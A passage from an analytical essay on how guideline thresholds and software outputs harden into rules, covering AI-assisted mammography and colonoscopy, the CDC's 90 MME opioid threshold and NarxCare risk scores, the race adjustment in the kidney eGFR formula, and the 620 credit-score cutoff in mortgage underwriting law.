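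Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not produce more false alarms. In the interim results, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings for the AI group. Cancers found between screenings, which are often aggressive, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

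Most of the improvement in the detection rate came from finding more cancers at screening, with 338 in the AI group and 262 in the other. The cancers found between screenings numbered 82 and 93, respectively. Some of the extra 76 cancers found at screening would have become dangerous, and early treatment may save those women, but others might never have caused symptoms. The trial did not measure deaths, so its results don't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

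The trial supports a hospital that adopts the system more strongly than it counts against one that does not. It met its main aim of showing that screening with AI support leads to no more cancers surfacing between screenings than having two radiologists read each scan. A hospital that still uses two radiologists can reply that patients screened that way did not clearly do worse on that measure. The result also does not transfer directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

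An AI system that nearly halves the number of readings may save more than it costs, which would make the burden in the Hand formula negative. A hospital could then no longer defend its refusal to use the system as a matter of expense, and would have to rely on doubts about how well the software performs with the hospital's patients and equipment.

### What current guidelines ask of doctors

Medical bodies have so far allowed doctors to use AI without requiring it. The American Diabetes Association's *Standards of Care in Diabetes* (2025) lists retinal photographs read by approved AI as a suitable way to screen for eye disease, especially where specialists are hard to reach. In January 2025, NICE concluded that hospitals in England could use four AI products that look for fractures on X-rays while researchers collect more evidence. In February 2025, the British government announced a trial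 of AI in mammography with nearly 700,000 women, so a decision on using AI in national screening will wait for the results.

Expert panels have reached different conclusions about software that assists colonoscopy. The software analyzes the video during the examination and highlights possible polyps, growths that can develop into bowel cancer. In trials it helps doctors find more polyps, but many of the extra ones are small and may never cause harm. In 2025 an international panel in *The BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use, while the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against it.

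A doctor who works without the software could cite the *BMJ* panel under section 6(b), if a judge accepted the panel as authoritative. The American association offers no equivalent support for using the software, but does not advise against it. Where a guideline approves a tool, as with retinal screening, the word "may" protects doctors who use the tool but gives patients little support for a claim against doctors who refer them to an eye doctor instead.

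When a guideline permits a tool, doctors may eventually be expected to use it. If most clinics took up retinal AI because a guideline allowed it, colleagues might come to regard a clinic with neither the software nor a specialist as incompetent. Mock jurors already tend to blame a radiologist who overrules an AI's correct flag. But such an expectation can form whether or not the tool benefits patients, as the fetal monitor shows. A guideline that requires regular review of the evidence gives the profession a chance to notice if the tool isn't helping.

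### When doctors get worse without the machine

A standard defined by competent peers also depends on what those peers can do. Froomkin and colleagues predicted that reliance on software would erode doctors' skill, and there is now some evidence of this in colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they continued to perform some without the software.

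The researchers looked only at those unaided examinations. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

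The study does not prove that the software caused the decline. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed. When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below their rate before it was introduced. If AI helps doctors find polyps, as trials suggest, something else may have lowered detection whether or not doctors used the software. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

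If the decline is real and widespread, a doctor who works unaided and finds adenomas in 25 per cent of patients would have ranked below her colleagues before the software arrived and above them a few months later, without improving. A jury that compared her with similar doctors in similar circumstances would expect less of her than before. A patient treated without the software, because the clinic lacks it or it has failed, would then be entitled to less skill than a year earlier.

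A written minimum is harder to erode in this way. In 2024 two American gastroenterology societies raised the minimum share of patients in whom a doctor should find an adenoma from 25 to 35 per cent. If doctors became worse at finding adenomas without AI, they would fall further below that minimum, but it would not drop to match. But if the societies based the next revision on doctors who work with AI, the minimum could rise above what most doctors can reach alone, and clinics would need the software to meet it.

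## An opioid dose limit and a kidney formula that became rules and were later revised

A written number can become stricter as institutions copy it, because its conditions are easily lost. This happened to an opioid dose in a 2016 guideline from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. A formula for kidney function had a different problem. For about two decades, it raised Black patients' results, which delayed their access to transplants. Both cases involve simple arithmetic and predate current AI, but official bodies have since revised both norms, so the revisions show how much of each survived.

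### What the guideline said about 90

Opioids differ in strength, so doctors convert doses into morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine with roughly the same effect. The conversion factor for oxycodone is 1.5. A patient who takes a 20 mg oxycodone tablet three times a day takes 60 mg a day, which is 60 × 1.5 = 90 MME.

*CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016) advised primary care doctors on treating chronic pain outside cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. It said that doctors should reassess the benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 MME a day, and should avoid raising it to 90 or "carefully justify" doing so (reproduced in Guideline Central's *Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain*). The advice was about raising doses, so it did not tell doctors to cut the dose of someone who had been stable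 on 120 MME for years, and it let a doctor with good reasons go above 90. For acute pain, the guideline advised that three days' supply is often enough and that patients rarely need more than seven.

### How the numbers became limits

Insurers adopted the dose figure. Oliva (2022), in *Dosing Discrimination*, reports that many payers, including Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers, refused to cover more than 90 MME a day, either altogether or without prior approval. Prior approval requires the doctor to justify the dose to the insurer, while a blanket limit allows no exceptions. Pharmacy software can enforce such limits by rejecting the claim while the patient waits at the counter.

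State legislatures mostly limited days of supply instead. The US health department's *Report to Congress on Opioid Prescribing Limitations* counted at least 33 states with statutory limits by April 2020. It lists four states with limits of three or four days, three with five days, 26 with seven days, and Nevada with 14. (These add up to 34, one more than the report's count.) Most of the laws made exceptions for professional judgment and for conditions such as cancer.

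A limit on days does not restrict the dose, since a week's supply satisfies a seven-day rule whether it provides 20 or 200 MME a day. Some authorities used thresholds for both days and dose. Arizona's Opioid Epidemic Act of 2018 barred most new prescriptions above 90 MME a day. HHS also cites an Alabama board rule that requires a check of the state's prescription records when a prescription exceeds seven days' supply or 50 MME a day.

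Other counts differ mainly because they define a limit differently:

- *Opioids and Chronic Pain* counts 23 states by mid-2017, including those that authorised another body to set the limit.
- *Changes in Postpartum Opioid Prescribing After Implementation of State Opioid Prescribing Limits* counts 36 states that introduced a limit on quantity or dosage for adults between July 2016 and January 2019.
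- *A Review of Federal and Statewide Guidelines and Their Effects on Orthopedics* counts only seven-day limits on initial prescriptions and finds 15 states in 2019.

The laws use the same seven-day figure as the guideline, which suggests copying, and HHS reports that many states modelled their rules on federal guidelines. But Massachusetts passed the first of these laws in March 2016, the same month CDC published the guideline, so some legislators were acting before they had the final text.

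Hospitals and clinics may have put the most direct pressure on doctors. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* suggests that the guideline had its greatest effect by leading these organisations to believe they could be liable if their doctors departed from it. A hospital or clinic can suspend a doctor's right to practise there, so doctors had a strong reason to stay below 90 whatever legal weight a court would give the guideline. This is the article's impression, and it found no systematic study of the question.

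### The 2022 revision

CDC replaced the guideline in November 2022. In *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain*, Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022) wrote that some policies supposedly based on the earlier document went well beyond it. Institutions had applied it to cancer patients and to people receiving medication for opioid addiction, and treated its dose thresholds as rigid limits. Some doctors had cut doses rapidly without their patients' agreement, or stopped treating patients. According to the new guideline, these actions contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour.

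None of the 12 new recommendations contains a dose figure. *CDC Emphasizes Opioid Guideline is Voluntary* (Houck, 2022) shows that 50 MME remains in the accompanying advice, where the CDC tells doctors to pause and reassess before raising a dose to that level because further increases tend to bring smaller benefits relative to the risks. The CDC also tells insurers, health systems and state medical boards not to turn the guideline into rigid standards.

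CDC could only ask for changes, since it cannot repeal a state law or rewrite an insurer's policy. Dowell and colleagues reported that about half the states still had laws limiting first prescriptions for acute pain to seven days or less. There appears to be no current national count of how many such laws remain or how many insurers still use 90 as a dose limit.

### What the guideline changed

American doctors prescribed four times as many opioids in 2010 as in 1999, but prescriptions began to fall after 2012, about four years before the guideline. A drop after 2016 is therefore weak evidence that the guideline or a state law caused it. If a state's prescriptions fell from 100 to 95 to 90 in the two years before a new law, for example, one would expect a further fall to 85 even without the law.

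The guideline's effect must be measured against that trend. *State-to-State Variation in Opioid Dispensing Changes* describes earlier evaluations in which prescribing fell faster after the guideline than before it, including at high doses. The faster decline is reasonable evidence that the guideline had an effect, though insurers and states introduced other measures at about the same time.

The evidence for the state laws is weaker. HHS reviewed 29 studies of government limits and guidelines. Most found reductions in prescribing, but most did not adjust for the decline already under way, and only 12 looked at what happened to patients. A later study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* found that state laws to curb opioids had no effect on prescribing to commercially insured adults, according to Patient Care Online's *Study* (2022). A limit on first prescriptions for acute pain may have little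 effect when doctors are already prescribing less.

Checks at the pharmacy had a clearer immediate effect. Duke University's *Medicare Safety Policy Curbed High-Risk Opioid Prescribing, Long-Term Success Uncertain* reports that high-dose prescriptions involving several prescribers fell by more than 36 per cent after Medicare introduced a set of opioid safeguards, though this improvement did not last. The share of patients who moved from short-term to long-term use also fell at first, by nearly 14 per cent, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by the end of the study.

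### A risk score from prescription records

Doctors may also see a risk score when they look up a patient's prescriptions. Every state has authorised a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, turns these records into scores from 000 to 999.

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2024) works through the narcotic score of an invented patient. The software ranks the patient from 0 to 99 against others in the state on each of five measures, averages each rank over four periods of up to two years, and weights the results:

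| Measure | Average rank | Weight | Rank × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose in MME | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping prescriptions | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63. The software then appends the number of active narcotic prescriptions as the last digit. This patient has two, so the score is 632.

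Because the score is based on a ranking, it depends on how other patients are treated. If doctors across the state prescribed less and the company updated its reference tables, a patient whose prescriptions had not changed would rank higher, and the same treatment would look more extreme. Doctors without the tool fell further behind in a similar way in the earlier numerical model of drift.

A separate overdose risk score compares the patient's records with those of people who died of an unintentional overdose. The version that Bamboo Health documented in 2023 had nine inputs, all from the state database. They covered opioid and sedative doses over different periods, the number of prescribers and pharmacies, and the number of prescriptions above 120 MME a day. The total opioid dose over the past year had the most weight, at 25 to 30 per cent. Doses include medicines that treat opioid addiction,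 so being treated for addiction can raise a patient's score.

### Why a doctor might obey the score

Before 2007, no state required doctors to consult its prescription database, but by 2019 just over half of states did in at least some circumstances. These laws require doctors to check the prescription records, not the score, but a doctor who opens the records through NarxCare sees both.

Oliva argues that doctors cannot safely ignore what they see. The Drug Enforcement Administration and other agencies use the same databases to look for doctors who prescribe too much, and a doctor who is investigated can lose her licence or go to prison. Turning away a patient with a high score carries much less legal risk. The patient then has to find another doctor and perhaps another pharmacy, which raises the score further.

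On this argument, a score could become a rule without any law adopting it. But much of the research Oliva cites on doctors' behaviour concerns the databases and the fear of investigation, and does not isolate the effect of the scores. The evidence about the scores is largely patients' accounts. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, Elizabeth Amirault recalled a nurse practitioner at an Indiana hospital telling her in August 2022, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." If her recollection is right, he used the score as a limit. One account cannot show how often this happens, and she had been refused the drug before without anyone mentioning a score.

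Bamboo Health rejects much of the criticism. Oliva wrote that the software used patients' criminal records, histories of sexual trauma, payment methods and travel distances. In its *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*, the company denies that NarxCare has ever contained criminal or sexual-assault histories and says that its scores do not use payment method. None of these items is among the nine published inputs to the 2023 version of the overdose score, which supports the company's account of that version. Bamboo Health also tells users that a score should never be the sole reason to refuse medication. This instruction addresses the right problem but does not remove doctors' fear of being investigated.

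The company is less convincing when it denies that the overdose score predicts anything. Its own technical overview describes the score as an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death", which a doctor would almost certainly read as a prediction.

Estimates of how widely the software is used also conflict. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of 54 monitoring programmes use it, while Bamboo Health reports more than 20 states. The company runs databases for more than 40 states and territories, not all of which use NarxCare, which may explain part of the difference.

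### How well the overdose score works

Bamboo Health trained the overdose score on more than 5,000 overdose deaths and 500,000 other patients in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016. It later tested the score on about 400 deaths and 32,000 other patients in a second state.

| Measure | Original state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths the score flagged | 57% | 63% |
| Share of other patients it correctly left unflagged | 81% | 41% |
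| Share of flagged patients who had died (precision) | 75% | 52% |

In the second state, the score wrongly flagged 59 per cent of the patients who had not died. The company points out that in the period the later data cover, illicit opioids, which the databases do not record, caused many more of the deaths, and more patients were taking medication for addiction.

The precision figures are much higher than they would be in a clinic. They are consistent with a calculation in which half the patients had died, since 63 ÷ (63 + 59) is about 52 per cent. With the second state's actual numbers, the score would flag 252 of the 400 people who died and 18,880 of the 32,000 who did not. Only 1.3 per cent of flagged patients would have died, barely more than 1.2 per cent of all patients in the sample. Very high scores were more informative, since the odds of death for patients who scored 600 or more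 were 4.4 times those for patients who scored below 200.

In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the score from its published description. Their models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, far below the company's 0.75. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, but the arithmetic above also helps to explain the gap. Their models predicted different outcomes from the company's, such as treatment for addiction, and in one dataset only about 1 per cent of patients had the outcome. Even an equally good model would have much lower precision there.

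There is little independent evidence on NarxCare. Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022) summarises a study of 1,523 people collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. The study found the narcotic score useful for initial screening. Oliva notes that it did not test the overdose score and left out people with complex chronic pain, whom a false alarm could harm most.

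*A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found three small studies of the overdose score's accuracy and none of its effect on patients. By contrast, the Veterans Health Administration tested its own tool, STORM, on more than a million patients and used randomised designs to study its effects on care.

Without such a study of NarxCare, nobody can say how much the scores contributed to the fall in prescribing or to the harm that CDC described. The decline that began in 2012, the guideline, insurers' limits and fear of investigation could also lead a clinic to refuse a patient. Even so, *Disability Discrimination by Clinical Algorithm* (Pendo and Oliva, 2024) argues that a clinic can violate federal disability law if it refuses treatment because of a score without assessing the patient individually.

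### How race entered the kidney estimate

Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Doctors use its level to estimate the glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. In the United States, a patient can generally start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or when dialysis begins.

An equation published in 1999 included race, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average and therefore more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this claim a misconception without evidence. The 1999 equation raised every Black patient's estimated kidney function by 21 per cent. Later versions reduced the increase to 16 per cent, or 8 per cent if they also used a second blood marker.

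A Black patient whose estimate would be 18 without the adjustment has an estimate of 18 × 1.16 = 20.9 with the 16 per cent increase, so she cannot yet start to accumulate waiting time. A white patient with the same age, sex and blood test result has an estimate of 18 and can. The Black patient's adjusted estimate reaches 20 only when her unadjusted estimate has fallen to 17.2. If her unadjusted estimate falls by 2 points a year, the adjustment delays her by about 1.4 years, the time it takes to fall from 20 to 17.2.

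The delays in real patients were similar in length. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients with kidney disease and found that the adjustment raised their estimates by 4.8 points on average. Without the adjustment, the median time until a patient's estimate fell below 20 was 1.9 years shorter.

Laboratories automatically estimated kidney function from a routine blood test, and their reports often gave one value for African American patients and another for everyone else. A doctor could apply the adjustment without deciding that race mattered or even knowing the equation. The adjustment then affected transplants because the waiting-time rule used the estimate regardless of how the laboratory had calculated it.

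### How the transplant network reversed it

In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force on the use of race in the equation. Some experts believed that removing race would sacrifice accuracy for political reasons, while others considered a single Black-or-not category unscientific. An earlier study had found the adjusted estimate closer to measured kidney function across the full range, but the cohort study, which used the same patients, found it less close near the transplant threshold, where accuracy matters most for decisions about transplants.

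The task force recommended a race-free equation in 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplant centres, required race-neutral estimates from 27 July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this did not at first help Black patients already on the list. A second rule, in force from 5 January 2023, gave every centre a year to find those patients and apply to have their waiting time backdated.

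Obayemi and colleagues examined the results at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where the network had identified 274 Black patients for review. Of these, 109 gained time, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. The gains ranged from one month to 21 years and totaled 298 years. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney.

Most of the others missed out because the centre could not find a qualifying old test. This affected 104 patients, often because another clinic or laboratory had done their blood work. Another 26 had left the list, 26 had already received a transplant and nine had died. Two other centres restored waiting time to 26 and 54 per cent of their eligible patients, so Northwestern's 40 per cent was not unusual.

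### What survived each revision

The transplant network could end the race adjustment quickly because it controlled the rule that used the estimate to decide when patients qualified. Every centre had to follow the rule, and centres could use old blood tests to work out when a patient should have qualified. The network kept the threshold of 20 and changed only how centres calculated the estimate.

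CDC had no such control over the dose limit of 90. Insurers, legislatures and clinics had each made their own version of the recommendation, and each would have to withdraw it separately. Software settings also have to be changed separately. Bamboo Health lets the officials who run a state's database choose the daily dose at which NarxCare displays an alert. A state that chose 90 under the old guideline would keep that alert until an official changed it.

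The opioid revision also offered patients no remedy for past decisions, whereas Black kidney patients with the right records could recover years of waiting time. A patient whose doctor had stopped a stable opioid prescription to stay below 90 could ask for it again, but the 2022 guideline did not require the doctor to prescribe it or the insurer to pay for it.

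## Credit scores in lending law and in ideas of fairness

In American home lending, a credit score of 620 began as advice on how carefully to review an application and later became a minimum. The 90 MME threshold in pain treatment has a similar history, but mortgage law went further than opioid policy. From 2014, it let lenders use a result from a mortgage buyer's software to show that they had met a legal duty to lend responsibly.

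### What a credit score is and which scoring systems the law accepts

A credit score is a number that ranks a person's risk of default, based on her borrowing record. The best-known American score, from the company FICO, runs from 300 to 850. About 35 per cent of it depends on whether the person has paid on time and 30 per cent on how much she owes. The rest depends on the length of her record, her recent borrowing and the kinds of credit she uses.

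The credit score scale has no natural dividing line. In an invented example, ten borrowers with a score of 620 repay for every one who defaults, and these odds double with every 40 points. The default rate is then 9.2 per cent at 619, 9.1 per cent at 620, 4.8 per cent at 660 and 2.4 per cent at 700. A lender that accepts 620 and refuses 619 treats borrowers with almost the same risk differently, and its cutoff encodes a norm about how much risk is acceptable.

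Lenders were already using statistical scoring when Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. The Act at first banned discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, age and several other characteristics. Age was awkward because it helps to predict repayment, so Congress let lenders keep it in scoring systems that were "demonstrably and statistically sound". Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets four conditions for such a system:

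- It rests on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
- Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- Someone revalidates it periodically and adjusts it if its predictions get worse.

A lender whose system meets these conditions may award points for age, as long as it does not count age against applicants who are 62 or older. A loan officer who relies on judgment may consider age only as evidence of something else that affects repayment, such as how soon an applicant's income will fall at retirement. The conditions describe how statisticians build and test a scoring formula, so lawmakers took part of their standard of fair treatment from the practice they were regulating. They adopted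 only the method, and Regulation B lets lenders choose their own cutoffs.

Lending law also requires a lender that gives reasons for refusing an applicant to name the specific factors, such as recent late payments, rather than just state that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

### How 620 became a minimum

Congress created the companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy mortgages from lenders, which can then use the money for new loans. They buy more than a third of American mortgages, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), so lenders pay close attention to what they will accept. In 1995 both companies recommended that lenders use FICO scores. In a letter that July, Freddie Mac said that applications with scores above 660 needed only a basic review, those between 620 and 660 needed a fuller one, and those below 620 called for caution, though lenders could still approve them.

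In the same year the companies released automated underwriting systems, software that decides whether a loan application meets a buyer's or lender's criteria. A timeline from Fannie Mae shows that its system, Desktop Underwriter, at first relied mainly on credit scores. In 2000 the company replaced them with its own assessment of the borrower's credit record and other facts. But the software also came to apply a minimum score, which Fannie Mae raised from 580 to 620 in 2009, after the housing crash. From then on, the software did not assess borrowers who scored below 620, even though the assessment itself did not use the score.

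Some lenders set even higher minimums. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can make a lender buy back a loan that didn't meet their rules. Pew reports that many lenders add stricter standards of their own, known as overlays, to reduce such risks.

Home-purchase loans to borrowers near the cutoff, with scores from 601 to 660, fell from 1.08 million in 2000 to 293,000 in 2024. Rising scores explain only a little of this decline. Between 2005 and 2024, the share of adults with scores from 600 to 699 fell by 2.3 percentage points, while their share of mortgages fell by 13.3 points. The 620 minimum cannot fully explain the decline either, since most people in this range scored above it. Lenders and regulators became more cautious in several ways after the crash.

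### Why lenders treated 619 and 620 differently

Economists disagree about why the cutoff affected lending so much before the crash. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) argued in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that loans at or above the cutoff were easier to resell. During the housing boom, banks pooled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. If investors preferred loans with scores of at least 620, a lender could expect to sell those loans quickly and had less reason to check them carefully.

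Keys and colleagues examined subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers, from 2001 to 2006, focusing on loans with little proof of income, where a lender's own checks matter most. About twice as many of these loans reached investors just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, yet they defaulted 10 to 25 per cent more often. While Georgia and New Jersey had laws that made some risky loans harder to resell, the jump in lending at 620 shrank and the difference in defaults disappeared.

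Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, proposed that lenders had taken the 620 cutoff from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidelines. If lenders routinely reviewed applications below 620 more thoroughly, they would reject more of them, and the borrowers they accepted would default less often. The same jumps in the number of loans and the default rate would then appear at 620 even if investors had no preference for loans above it.

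Bubb and Kaufman tried to separate the explanations by looking for loans whose chance of resale did not change at 620. They found that lending and defaults still jumped there, even among loans that lenders had kept. Resale cannot easily explain these jumps, so the guidelines are the more convincing origin of the cutoff. Keys and colleagues also traced 620 to the guidelines, but disagreed with Bubb and Kaufman about what made it effective. Their evidence from Georgia and New Jersey suggests that investors' demand may have strengthened lenders' use of the cutoff in the subprime market, even if it did not create the practice.

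### What happened when the minimum was removed

On 16 November 2025, Fannie Mae stopped applying its minimum credit score of 620 to new applications in Desktop Underwriter. It replaced the score with a minimum standard based on the software's own risk assessment, according to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, as National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* reports.

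Fannie Mae did not expect many more approvals, forecasting a "negligible impact" in its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, and it still required lenders to supply a credit score with every loan they sold to it. It also kept minimum scores for loans that a person underwrites without the software, according to its *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026), so human underwriters must still apply a type of cutoff that the software has dropped.

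Lenders could keep their own minimums (WTOP, *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement*, 2025), and some did. A year after the change, *The 10 Best Conventional Mortgage Lenders* (Flanagan, 2026) listed a minimum of 620 for Rocket Mortgage's standard fixed-rate loans and 600 for a Rocket programme for buyers with lower incomes. Rocket had made more conventional home-purchase loans over the previous three years than any other lender in the comparison. HSBC listed 620 for one of its programmes, and Citibank did not publish a minimum on the pages Flanagan reviewed.

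These examples show that a lender's rule can outlast the software setting behind it. A lender has little reason to drop the 620 cutoff if it still fears having to buy loans back and expects that dropping it would add few approvals. The examples don't show how many lenders kept the cutoff, and a published minimum may differ from what a lender does with a particular application.

### A software result as proof of responsible lending

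After the crash, Congress required mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower could repay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, issued detailed rules in 2013, which took effect in January 2014. A lender that violates this requirement may owe damages, and the borrower can use the violation as a defence in a foreclosure case.

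Like doctors under negligence law, lenders cannot be sure that a court will later agree that their judgment was reasonable. Congress responded by creating the "qualified mortgage", a loan that the law presumes to meet the lender's duty to check that the borrower can repay. CFPB (2019) explains that this presumption is conclusive unless the loan is "higher-priced", when the borrower may try to rebut it. Most qualified mortgages were not higher-priced, so they had a safe harbour.

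Under the general definition, a borrower's monthly debts, including the new mortgage, could not exceed 43 per cent of her monthly income. The CFPB thought some lending above this limit was responsible, and more than 20 per cent of mortgages had historically exceeded it. It therefore temporarily waived the limit, while the market recovered, for loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy, provided they avoided certain risky features and stayed within a limit on fees.

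An official interpretation, comment 43(e)(4)-4, allowed the lender to establish that a loan was eligible by relying on an "Approve/Eligible" result from Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or the equivalent result from Freddie Mac's system. The lender could also check the loan against the companies' written guides. In July 2013 the CFPB clarified that a lender relying on a software result must have entered accurate information and satisfied any conditions that came with the result, except those unrelated to credit risk. The lender did not have to sell the loan to either company.

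Suppose a borrower earns $6,000 a month and would pay $2,700 of it, or 45 per cent, towards the new mortgage and her other debts. That is $120 over the general limit of $2,580. The lender could still make the loan, but it might later have to persuade a court that it reasonably judged her able to repay. If it instead runs her application through Desktop Underwriter and receives "Approve/Eligible", the loan can be a qualified mortgage. If the loan also meets the limits on features and fees and is not higher-priced, she cannot win a claim that the lender misjudged her ability to repay.

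Now suppose the lender's documents supported an income of only $5,200, so that her debts were 52 per cent of it. If the software would have refused the loan at that income, its approval was invalid and the loan was never a qualified mortgage. The CFPB gave a similar example, in which a lender reports an income of $50,000 a year that its paperwork does not support. A small error that would not have changed the result does not invalidate the approval.

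This is unusually direct evidence of an encoded norm entering the law, because Desktop Underwriter had been available since 1995, long before the duty existed, and the official comment named it. The CFPB adopted the norm deliberately. It wanted standards that lenders already knew, and both companies had been under federal control since 2008. But it did not trust common practice in general. An early draft of the rules would have let any lender look to "widely accepted" underwriting standards when judging a borrower's ability to repay. The CFPB dropped that provision because it might distract lenders from making their own reasonable judgments and discourage innovation.

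Once the law relied on the software, a software update could change which loans the law presumed to be responsible. The CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019) describes one such update in July 2017. Fannie Mae had required borrowers with debts above 45 per cent of income to meet extra conditions, including savings equal to 12 months of payments. The update removed those conditions for debts of up to 50 per cent, and it did not require a new CFPB rule. Loans to borrowers with debts above 45 per cent of income rose from 6 per cent of the company's purchases in June to 19 per cent in December. Fannie Mae had not expected so large a rise, and it tightened the criteria in March 2018, again without needing a new CFPB rule.

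### Who gained and lost from the presumption

The CFPB had expected the temporary route to become less important as private investors returned to the market. Instead, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's share of conventional home-purchase loans of up to $417,000 rose from 69 per cent in 2013 to 71 per cent in 2017. The increase is too small to show that the rule caused their dominance, which predated it. Lenders also had other reasons to prefer the companies' standards. They could sell eligible loans easily, and they complained that the general definition's instructions for calculating income and debt were unclear. Those instructions filled 11 pages and never changed, while Fannie Mae's guidance on the same topics filled 108 pages and changed often.

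By 2018 many borrowers depended on the temporary route. The CFPB estimated that about 957,000 loans that year, or 16 per cent of new home loans, exceeded the 43 per cent limit and qualified only because one of the companies could buy them.

The effect of the presumption is easier to see among borrowers who could not use the route, usually because their loans were too large for the companies to buy. The CFPB used application records from nine large lenders to estimate that, from 2014 to 2016, the rule eliminated 63 to 70 per cent of ineligible home-purchase loans to borrowers with debts above 43 per cent of income. It found no such loss of access among borrowers with similar debts whose loans were eligible.

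The missing loans do not seem to have been especially risky. Approval rates fell for ineligible applicants at every level of income and credit score. If lenders had been turning away the people least likely to repay, fewer of the remaining borrowers should have fallen behind, but their delinquency rate stayed at 0.6 per cent. The CFPB concluded that lenders were probably trying to avoid lawsuits. The law still allowed them to lend above 43 per cent after a reasonable assessment, but in this part of the market the conditions of the safe harbour nearly became a minimum standard.

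The rule affected a small group. The eliminated loans made up 1.5 to 2 per cent of the nine lenders' home-purchase lending, and the rule had much less effect on people refinancing a mortgage. Across the whole market, 97 to 99 per cent of the loans made in 2013 would have qualified if the rule had already applied. The nine lenders were also large, and small lenders had a separate, more generous definition.

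The CFPB also checked whether lenders ran loans through the software just to obtain legal protection. If they did, the number of loans the software approved for each one the companies bought should have risen. The regulator found no such rise overall but saw signs of one among borrowers above the 43 per cent limit, though market trends may explain part of it.

### From a debt limit to a price limit

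In December 2020 the CFPB dropped the 43 per cent limit. Under its *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020), most loans qualify if their annual percentage rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above the average prime offer rate, a benchmark for comparable loans to low-risk borrowers. The presumption is conclusive if the difference is less than 1.5 points. Lenders must still consider a borrower's debts and income, but the rule sets no maximum ratio of debt to income.

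The legal outcome for the borrower with debts at 45 per cent of income now depends on the price of her loan. Suppose the benchmark is 6.5 per cent. At an annual rate of 7.5 per cent, the difference is 1 point and the lender has a safe harbour. At 8.3 per cent, the difference is 1.8 points, so the loan qualifies but she may try to rebut the presumption. At 9 per cent, the difference is 2.5 points and the loan does not qualify under the general definition.

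The rule specifies no minimum credit score, but a low score can still weaken or remove the lender's protection by raising the price of the loan. Pew notes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge higher fees on loans to people with lower scores, and that some lenders pass these fees on to borrowers.

The temporary route was due to close in January 2021, but the CFPB first tied its end to the new rule and then, because of the pandemic, postponed the compliance deadline to 1 October 2022 (CFPB, 2021). Since then, "Approve/Eligible" has not been enough to establish that a loan Fannie Mae could buy is a qualified mortgage. Lenders have kept using the software for business reasons. According to Pew, four automated systems run by the two companies and federal agencies evaluated about 87 per cent of the mortgages made between 2018 and 2024.

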